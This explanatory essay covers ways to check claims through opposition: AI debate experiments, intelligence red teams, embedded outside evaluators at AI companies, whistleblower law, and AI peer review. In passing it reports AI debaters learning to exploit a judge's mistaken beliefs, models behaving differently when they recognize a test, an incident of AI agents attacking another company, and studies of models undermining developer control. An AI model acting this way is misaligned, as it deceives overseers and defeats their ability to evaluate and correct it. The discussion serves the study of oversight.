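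Irving, Christiano and Amodei supported the idea with a similar argument from the theory of computation. A judge who can do only quick calculations and hears from one adviser can settle problems whose answers have a proof short enough to check (the class NP). If two debaters argue perfectly, the same judge can settle every problem that a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it took (the class PSPACE). Most experts believe PSPACE is far larger than NP. In a small test they ran, the judge was a program that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9 percent when two debaters chose them to support rival answers.

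In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates written by people did not help judges answer hard questions about a long text. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues got much better results with language models as debaters. Two models that had read a story argued for rival answers to a question about it, quoting passages that a program checked for accuracy. Human judges who had not read the story were right 88 percent of the time after a debate and 60 percent without one. For weaker language models acting as judges, also without the story, the figures were 76 and 48 percent. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate.

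The debaters in that experiment had a text that the judges lacked. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, tested whether debate helps when the judge can see everything but reasons less well. Their judges were language models, and the tasks included reading, mathematics, programming and logic. On every kind of task, judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. Judges did better with debate than alone on reading tasks where the text was hidden from them, but the results on the other tasks were mixed. So in these tests, debate helped most clearly by giving judges evidence they did not have.

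Having an opponent seems to matter. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained one model to win debates and another to persuade a judge unopposed. Debate training made judges more accurate, but training in unopposed persuasion did not.

Debate can also fail because an argument is too tangled to judge. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could present a long argument in which every step looked reasonable, so that the honest debater knew the conclusion was false but could not find the mistake. Suppose an argument depends on 100 steps, each with an independent 99 percent chance of being right. The chance that they are all right is only 37 percent (0.99 to the power 100). An honest debater can reasonably reply that there is probably an error somewhere, but any step the judge examines will almost certainly look fine. The judge cannot reject all such arguments either,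 because many true claims also need long arguments, and a dishonest debater could raise the same objection to those.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a remedy. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability and does not have to find the false one. The prover then argues that one of the estimates is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. They proved that an honest debater can win this game without doing more computation than a dishonest one, as long as small errors in the probabilities do not change the overall answer. An argument that depends on 100 steps would probably fail that condition. If the estimator thought each step 98 percent likely instead of 99, the probability of the whole argument would fall from 37 to 13 percent.

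### When debaters and judge share an error

A lie is easy to refute only if the opponent knows why it is false and the judge will accept the refutation. Neither condition holds if the debaters and the judge all make the same mistake. For example, two language models trained only on biology textbooks from 1940 could debate whether a human cell has 46 or 48 chromosomes, before a judge who learned from the same books. If the models chose their own sides, both would defend 48 and there would be no debate. A model assigned to defend 46 would be right but would have hardly any evidence to offer.

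Training AI debaters can make shared errors worse, because it rewards them for convincing the judge. If the judge holds a mistaken belief, a debater will win more often by appealing to it than by contradicting it. Developers who measured success by the judge's verdicts would not notice the problem. Goel and colleagues found a related bias in AI graders, which gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

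Copies of one model are convenient debaters because they are evenly matched, but they share most of their blind spots. Debaters from different companies would help somewhat, but probably not much, because such models often accept the same false claims. A judge with different training or expertise could help more, but only if a debater finds an argument the judge would accept. Debaters that can run a calculation, order a measurement or search for documents are more likely to correct a shared error than debaters that argue from memory.

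## Red teams and outside assessors

A red team is a group charged with attacking a plan, product or conclusion to find its faults. Unlike a debater who argues from memory, it can often examine the thing in dispute, for instance by reading the secret files or trying to break into the building. Governments have used such critics for decades, and in 2026 AI companies began to let outside assessors work inside their offices. How much force a critic has depends largely on four conditions:

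- Independence: the critic loses nothing by reaching an unwelcome conclusion, and did not get the job by already holding a welcome one.
- Access: the critic can see the evidence that the organization relied on, and can look for more.
- Authority to be heard: someone with the power to change the decision has to read the criticism and answer it.
- Freedom to publish: outsiders can learn what the critic found, even if the organization ignores it.

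Strength in one condition can partly make up for weakness in another. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have no special access to a company but have a strong reason to publicize its faults.

### Team B and Soviet forces

In 1976 the CIA let outside experts read the secret evidence behind its estimates of Soviet military strength and write rival estimates. The president's board of intelligence advisers had pressed for the exercise because it suspected the agency was underestimating the Soviet Union. Two outside teams studied air defense and missile accuracy. The third, which became famous as Team B, studied Soviet strategic aims under Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia.

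Team B had access to the evidence and a hearing from the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush. Leaks to the press soon made its conclusions public. The team's weakness was its membership, because according to its own report, the organizers deliberately chose people who took a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did.

The team made one criticism that deserved an answer, namely that CIA analysts assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. But its own estimates were too high. Anne Cahn, who examined the declassified report in *Team B: The Trillion Dollar Experiment* (1993), notes that the team expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when the real number was about 235. The team also treated one hypothesis in a way that no observation could have counted against. When it found no evidence that the Soviet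 navy could detect submarines without using sound, it suggested that the navy might therefore have deployed such a system in secret.

The CIA's own forecasts were not much better. In 1989 an internal review found that the agency had overestimated the growth of Soviet forces every year from 1974 to 1986, though Team B may have pushed some of the later forecasts up. Team B's organizers had picked members who were likely to err in the same direction as the agency, so the team was unlikely to correct the agency's errors. In 1978 the Senate Intelligence Committee criticized the team's one-sided membership.

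Pipes defended the selection by saying the exercise was meant to see how strong a case could be made for the more pessimistic view. That is a legitimate use of a red team, but readers should then treat the result as one side's argument. The CIA had no third team to argue that it was overestimating Soviet forces.

### Israel's office for contrary assessments

Israeli military intelligence has had a permanent office of critics since the 1973 war, when its analysts dismissed signs that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. The office's nickname, *Ipcha Mistabra*, is an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite seems likely". Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the research division, describes the office's work in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). The office's experienced officers criticized the division's assessments, wrote papers arguing against them, and examined dangerous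 developments that nobody else expected. Their memos went straight to the director of military intelligence and the main decision makers.

By this account the office had access, a direct line to the top, and as much independence as an office inside an army can have, but Hamas still surprised Israel on October 7, 2023. The Israeli press reported that the head of the office had circulated papers that September warning that Hamas might soon choose a confrontation. Senior officers kept to the prevailing view that Israel had deterred Hamas. The army has not published the papers in full, so it is hard to judge how closely they anticipated the attack.

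Readers can easily dismiss an objection from someone whose job is to object. Suppose that 10 of every 100 assessments are wrong. If a critic has to argue against all 100, the fact that the critic objects doesn't help readers identify the wrong ones. If the critic is free to agree, and objects to 80 percent of the wrong assessments and 20 percent of the right ones, 8 objections are justified and 18 are not. An assessment that draws an objection then has a 31 percent chance of being wrong, compared with 10 percent for all assessments. When a critic is required to object, readers have to weigh the arguments themselves, and a busy commander may not do so.

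A real dissenter did no better in this case, although experiments suggest that authentic dissent is usually more effective than appointed dissent. Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman reported in *The New York Times* in November 2023 that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's battle plan more than a year before the attack. In July 2023 an analyst in the signals intelligence unit warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel praised the analysis but considered the scenario imaginary. Neither the analyst nor the office could make a commander respond, for example by moving troops or stating what further evidence would justify moving them.

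### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a longtime CIA officer, designed a procedure to make analysts consider rival explanations even when no critic is present. He set out the analysis of competing hypotheses in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). In outline, an analyst should:

1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who hold different views.
2. List the evidence, including things that ought to have happened under some hypothesis but did not.
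3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and mark whether they are consistent.
4. Set aside evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well.
5. Try to reject hypotheses, and favor the one with the least evidence against it instead of the one with the most support.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items that could be mistaken or planted.
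7. Report how likely each hypothesis is, and which future events would change the answer.

Suppose a country has moved tanks to its neighbor's border. It may be holding an exercise, bluffing to win concessions or preparing to invade.

| Evidence | Exercise | Bluff | Invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks have moved to the border | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The government has made no demands | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
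| Field hospitals have quietly stocked fresh blood | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Soldiers' leave for next month still stands | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |

The tanks are the most alarming item, but they fit all three hypotheses and so do not help to choose among them. A bluff looks least likely because two items count against it, compared with one each for an exercise and an invasion.

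Counting inconsistencies cannot break this tie, because it ignores how strong each one is. Suppose an army is ten times as likely to stock fresh blood before an invasion as before an exercise, and twice as likely to let soldiers keep their leave before an exercise as before an invasion. Together, the two items favor invasion by 5 to 1. The matrix also leaves out how common each event is. If exercises are 20 times as common as invasions, the odds are still 4 to 1 in favor of an exercise.

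Controlled tests of analysis of competing hypotheses have been discouraging. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not on a problem with known probabilities. Those trained in it did not follow all of its steps. There was mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits existing beliefs, and it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate. In an earlier experiment by Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008), the method reduced this bias only among people with no professional experience in intelligence analysis.

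In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami found that analysts who used Heuer's method were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of analysts who used no particular method. The researchers then adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent. For example, 60, 50 and 40 percent for three rival hypotheses would become about 40, 33 and 27. Making this adjustment and then averaging the probabilities across analysts cut the average error by 61 percent.

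These experiments were small and used well-defined problems with all the evidence supplied. They did not test whether a matrix helps a reviewer find the weak point in someone else's reasoning, which may be its best use. But an agency that wants more accurate probabilities has better reason to collect separate estimates and average them than to require a matrix.

### Outside assessors at AI companies

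AI developers hold most of the evidence about whether their models are safe, and until recently outsiders usually tested only a finished model shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, argues that this is too late. A model can do damage inside the company long before the public sees it, and much of the risk depends on the company's own procedures. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. The paper points to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually tested.

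Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic described its arrangement the next month in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Its main partner is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks.

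OpenAI's agreements with four organizations, which it announced in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower. Apollo Research is to study whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is to review OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception. METR is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire studies what happens inside AI models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

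The following terms come from Anthropic's announcement, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), statements by Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks |
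| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and past records |
| What the company can remove | Information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavorable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
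| What the assessor can say about the limits | Whether a redaction was justified | How redactions affect the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions |

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant its requests for more access. Transluce can publish results only on released models, so its public report cannot cover models used inside the company before release, which Apollo considers the most worrying. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes to that committee.

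The arrangements also differ in how they treat conversations with employees. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal chat. She says employees "help you find your blind spots." OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

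OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Security researchers commonly allow this, because publishing a flaw at once would help anyone who wanted to exploit it. The delay protects the company's users if it has a fixed deadline, but it would mainly protect the company if the company could keep extending it.

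### What METR could publish

METR published two documents about Anthropic in November 2026 that test these conditions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This mixed verdict is more informative than an objection from a critic who always objects. METR reached it after seeing a private version of the company's report.

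The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories in its October announcement. METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

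That list matters because selectively leaving out results without saying so can mislead people even when every published result is true, as in the simulations of tobacco propaganda. Readers of METR's assessment at least know that something is missing and roughly what it concerns. They still cannot check the reasoning, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second assessor might have read it differently.

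In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra objects to relying on assessors' judgment because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, and companies seldom make claims about it that are precise enough to verify. Accountants, by contrast, can audit a company because there are settled rules for stating profits and checking them. Cotra would therefore make the evidence public, so that many researchers could argue over it and work out standards. This seems right for most evidence about how models behave, but it is harder to apply to training details that would help competitors or criminals. For those, an assessor with good access is probably the best available substitute.

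METR's independence is also in dispute. METR relies on donations, although AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them. SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that relying on donations is not enough to make METR independent. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges adds that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges was writing in September, before Anthropic published its terms, but Anthropic can still revoke that authority, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

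Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics attack some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe. Such ties might make an assessor too alarmed, while friendships with a developer's employees might make one too lenient. Assessors and developers from the same circle may also share assumptions that neither thinks to question, even if they are honest. METR has found gaps in a developer's internal monitoring, which shows that outsiders can be useful despite such ties.

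Having several assessors does not necessarily help. The four at OpenAI mostly study different questions, so if one makes a mistake, the others are unlikely to catch it. METR works at both companies, which makes them easier to compare but also means that a blind spot of METR's could affect both. A developer could guard against this by giving the same evidence to two assessors with different backgrounds and publishing their conclusions separately. The assessors should not all come from one side, as the critics in the Team B exercise did.

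### Leaving, staying and legal protection

Outside assessors depend on employees who know where to look. By early October 2026, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. The company accused them of a "breach of trust", and they accused it of putting corporate interests above safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an internal investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. The researchers replied that working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits*. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the attack on Hugging Face.

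Without the internal evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the firings were justified. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes more broadly that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Justified or not, the firings may make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

Other safety staff left by choice. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Digital Market Reports wrote in October that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On October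 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, urged others to leave too in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman set out the general case for staying in an organization despite its faults. The members who care most about those faults are often the first to leave, and those who remain complain less. If every safety researcher who was worried about Anthropic resigned, METR's staff would have fewer people inside the company to tell them what they had missed. Hirschman also thought that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining could credibly leave, so a few well-explained resignations may strengthen the colleagues who stay. A dissenter inside a company does the most good where managers still have to answer objections. Someone whose warnings get no answer loses little influence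 by leaving and may gain the freedom to speak.

The law protects some people who raise concerns, mostly when they report to the authorities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers employees of the developers of the most advanced models whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against these employees for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

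These terms leave out many people and concerns. An engineer outside the safety teams may notice a danger first, and a worrying pattern in tests may not yet amount to a specific and substantial danger. The act does not list outside evaluators or journalists as recipients of protected reports, so it would probably not protect an employee who went to METR instead of the attorney general. The European Union's AI Act extends the bloc's general whistleblower law, which covers contractors as well as employees, to reports of AI Act violations. Senator Chuck Grassley proposed a federal law for AI whistleblowers in May 2025, but Congress had not passed it when California's act took effect.

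Outside testers have even less protection. California's act seems not to cover embedded assessors, because they are not the developer's employees, and their rights depend on their contracts. Researchers with no contract risk losing their accounts or being sued if their tests break a company's terms of service. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. Such a promise would let researchers test a company's models without being chosen by the company, though they would not have access to its internal evidence.

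## Peer review by people and by AI

In peer review, an editor or conference committee sends a new paper to several researchers in the field, often three, who list its faults and recommend whether to publish it. Their recommendations work like votes, so extra reviewers improve the verdict only to the extent that their errors differ. But an editor can act on a fault that only one reviewer noticed, so a second reviewer's list is useful mainly for the faults the first reviewer missed.

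Suppose a paper has 20 equally noticeable faults and each of three reviewers finds 6 of them. If they work independently, they will find about 13 between them, because the chance that all three miss a given fault is 0.7³, or 34 percent. If they all find the same 6, the second and third reports add no new faults, but an editor can put more trust in a criticism that several people made separately.

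People who review the same paper seldom make the same criticisms. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) cites a 1990 study by Donald Fiske and Louis Fogg in which two reviewers usually had no criticism in common.

### The NeurIPS consistency experiments

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice tested how much a paper's fate depends on who reviews it. In 2014 its organizers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the results for the 166 papers that completed the process:

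| | Committee 2 accepted | Committee 2 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 1 accepted | 22 | 21 |
| Committee 1 rejected | 22 | 101 |

The committees disagreed about 43 papers, or 26 percent. This rate is low only because both committees rejected most papers. The first committee accepted 43 papers, and the second rejected 21 of them, or about half. With so few accepted papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 38 to 62 percent.

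Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers and reported the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023). The two committees disagreed on 23.0 percent of the papers, and one rejected 50.6 percent of those the other accepted. The committees accepted 22.7 percent of papers on average. If they had chosen at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1 percent of papers, and one would have rejected 77 percent of the other's choices. The actual disagreement was therefore about a third lower than chance would predict. The committees were no less consistent than in 2014, although submissions had grown more than fivefold.

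### Whether the disagreement is useful

Some of this disagreement is noise. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked senior committee members about the 203 papers that had divided the committees, and got answers about 99 of them. In 48 percent of the answers, the respondent said the paper was borderline and could have gone either way.

In other cases, one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or earlier work that was too similar. The organizers rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because each had a fatal flaw. Papers have several reviewers because one may catch a problem that another misses.

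Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after adjusting for some reviewers being harsher than others, half of the variation in scores reflected qualities of the paper that reviewers agreed on, and the other half reflected one reviewer's view of one paper. That second half can include careless reading as well as expertise that the other reviewers lacked, and it is impossible to separate the two from the scores alone.

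They also warn against treating consistency as the goal. Two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. If committees make mistakes, it is better that they make different ones, so that no type of paper is rejected everywhere. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found that 427 had appeared at other conferences or in journals. One rejected paper has since received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

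### How good AI reviewers are

Language models can now write a review in minutes, and several conferences have begun to use or permit such reviews. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared individual criticisms from AI and human reviewers. They took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, along with the journals' own peer reviews, and had three AI agents review the same drafts. The agents could read the supplementary files and computer code and search the web, but each could make at most five criticisms. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms on whether each was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence.

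| Reviewer | Correct | Passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the top-rated human, but their correct criticisms were more often significant. Only GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human in the last column was statistically significant.

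The limit of five criticisms may have helped the AI reviewers by leaving less room for minor points. The top-rated humans wrote longer reviews, and their criticisms received 544 ratings that passed all three tests, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2. An author would therefore have received about twice as many useful criticisms from the best human reviewer as from the best AI.

The AI reviewers were good at laborious checks. GPT-5.2 compared one paper's equations with its code and found that readers could not tell which version of a formula the researchers had used. The scientist who rated this criticism said they don't regularly check code, because it takes too long. The AI reviewers' most common weakness was not knowing what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle-physics paper for not giving outsiders enough detail to repeat the analysis, but researchers at CERN, the European physics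 laboratory, keep such details internally and nobody expects them in a paper. The AI reviewers also said information was missing from papers that contained it.

More recent models may write better individual reviews than people do. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews by well-paid experts. Former journal editors and an AI judge from another company preferred the AI reviews on every measure, and the AI reviews had about a third as many incorrect claims. But the study compared single reviews and did not measure what would happen if journals switched entirely to AI reviewing.

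### How much AI reviewers repeat one another

Kim, Yoon and colleagues also paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. They counted a pair as a match if both were the same complaint about the same part of the paper. About 3 percent of pairs matched when both reviewers were human, and 21 percent when both were AI.

The 3 percent figure understates how much human reviewers overlap. Suppose two reviewers make eight criticisms each and have two in common. Only 2 of the 64 possible pairs match, or 3 percent, yet a quarter of each reviewer's criticisms also appear in the other's review. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that 25.8 percent of one person's criticisms also appeared in another person's review. Short lists raise the share of matching pairs. The AI reviews were about half as long as the human ones, which would roughly double the share but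 not explain a sevenfold difference. The limit of five may also have led every AI reviewer to choose the most obvious faults, and all three had the same instructions.

One AI reviewer covered 27.1 percent of a human reviewer's criticisms, about as many as another human reviewer did. Three AI reviewers would together have covered 61 percent if each had an independent 27.1 percent chance of making each criticism, but they covered 46.3 percent. Some shortfall is normal, because some faults are easier to see than others. The three AI reviewers commented on 83 percent of the parts of the paper that the human reviewers commented on, but often made a different criticism.

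Larger panels of AI reviewers also share errors. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. A single model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another person's did. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 people, because their errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors. The models' combined lists of weaknesses still left out 33 to 47 percent of those that people had raised. Panels of AI judges on other tasks show a similar loss.

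Mueller and colleagues measured agreement with people, who may themselves be wrong, so their results probably make AI panels look worse than they are. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports another result from the study. AI systems acting as the final decision-maker departed from the conference's real decision on 11.2 percent of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8 percent when they read the human reviews. The human reviews had an advantage because the conference had based its decisions on them.

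AI reviewers can also disagree sharply about the verdict without providing the kind of diversity an editor needs, because a harsh model and a lenient one may identify the same faults and differ only in how severely they rate them. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, asked four models to review 200 papers that leading journals had already published. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5 percent of the papers and another for all of them. When Hamroun planted a serious flaw in each paper, the models' detection rates ranged from 17.0 to 60.5 percent.

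Researchers have had limited success in making AI reviews more varied. Mueller and colleagues tried six remedies, including mixing different models and discouraging conformity, and none restored independent judgment while also improving the panel's scores. *ScholarPeer* (2026) describes a team of agents that searches the literature slightly differently on each run. Its reviews scored 0.31 on a measure of diversity, compared with 0.43 for human committees and as little as 0.01 for models trained to write reviews. Developers could make the problem worse by training new AI reviewers on AI-written reviews. In experiments on one family of models, *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) found that this made ratings bunch together and reviews of the same paper more alike.

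### Rising overlap at ICLR

Human reviewers who consult the same few models may also start to make the same criticisms. Gusev looked for this in almost 300,000 reviews from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, and in reviews from other conferences and journals. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, listed the problems that each review raised and grouped those that were the same. For two reviews of one paper, the overlap is:

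overlap = number of shared problems ÷ number of problems in the shorter list

If one reviewer raises six problems, another raises nine, and they share one, the overlap is 1/6, or about 17 percent.

Average overlap between reviews at ICLR rose from 12.0 percent for the 2026 conference to 21.3 percent for 2027. Reviews did not get shorter, but a third review raised an average of 5.46 problems that the first two had missed, down from 6.12. That is a drop of about one in nine, so authors lost less than the near doubling of overlap suggests.

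The level of overlap depends a lot on how researchers measure it. In the example of two reviewers who share two of their eight criticisms, Gusev's formula gives 25 percent, while counting pairs gives 3 percent. But the formula does not explain every difference between the studies. Even before chatbots, Gusev's figures for ICLR were only about 10 percent, well below the 25.8 percent for people who reviewed *Nature*-family papers. Overlap may vary by field, and the studies may also use different standards for deciding whether two criticisms describe the same problem. When Gusev had four models process the same sample of reviews, the overlap figures ranged from 10.9 to 14.8 percent. Overlap rose from 2026 to 2027 with all four models, so the trend is more reliable than the level.

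AI use probably contributed to the rise. Gusev ran a detector of AI-written text on the reviews, and it flagged 45 percent for the 2026 conference and 63 percent for 2027. Across the two years, two flagged reviews of a paper overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Because the comparison is within the same paper, the gap can't come from reviewers using AI more on papers with obvious faults. Similar writing style explains little of the gap, because having AI rewrite human reviews without changing their substance raised overlap by less than one percentage point.

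But the study cannot show how much of the rise AI caused, for several reasons:

- Overlap also rose between unflagged reviews, from 10.8 to 14.5 percent. Some of their authors may have used AI for ideas and written the text themselves.
- The detector flagged 39.5 percent of human reviews that AI had only polished, so a flag does not mean that AI supplied the criticisms.
- A second detector flagged about 17 percent of reviews in both years, even though overlap nearly doubled.
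- Reviewers who choose to use AI may differ from those who do not, for instance by having less time.
- ICLR's 2027 form asked for "critical weaknesses" instead of "weaknesses", which may have steered reviewers toward the same main faults.

The number of papers in the ICLR sample also more than doubled between the two years, and the additional papers may have had more obvious faults. An experiment that randomly assigned reviewers to work with or without AI could rule out most of these explanations.

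### The randomized trial at ICML

The organizers of ICML 2026, a third machine-learning conference, ran such an experiment but did not measure overlap. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes two policies. One banned reviewers from using language models. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. The organizers moved a random tenth of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy to the ban.

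The policy made almost no difference to acceptance rates or scores. The conference accepted 27.0 percent of papers under the ban and 26.5 percent under the permissive policy, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7 percent longer. In a separate comparison, reviewers randomly assigned to different policies gave the same paper nearly identical scores on average.

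In a survey after the trial, 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5 percent of those under the permissive policy admitted a use that it prohibited. Because so many reviewers broke the rules, the trial shows the effect of the policies rather than the effect of AI-written reviews.

The reviews could also have become more alike without changing the averages. For example, scores of 2, 3 and 4 have the same average as three scores of 3. Both policies could lead to the same number of acceptances even if one made reviewers miss the same faults more often. The organizers could check for this by measuring overlap in their existing reviews.

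### One AI reviewer or several

The evidence favors adding one AI reviewer to a human panel over replacing the panel with AI. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, 26 percent of the AI reviewers' criticisms appeared in no human review, and the scientists judged 82 percent of these correct. These criticisms were somewhat less likely to be highly significant than those that people had also made. A second or third AI reviewer would add less, because it would repeat much of what the first found.

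The AAAI conference tried this arrangement in 2026, adding one labeled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to exaggerate minor issues and make technical errors of their own.

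The benefit depends on the human reviewers staying independent. If they read the AI review first, they may adopt its criticisms and stop looking for others, so an editor should withhold it until they have submitted their own. Three reviewers who each consult the same model in private could resemble a panel of AI reviewers, and an editor could not easily tell.

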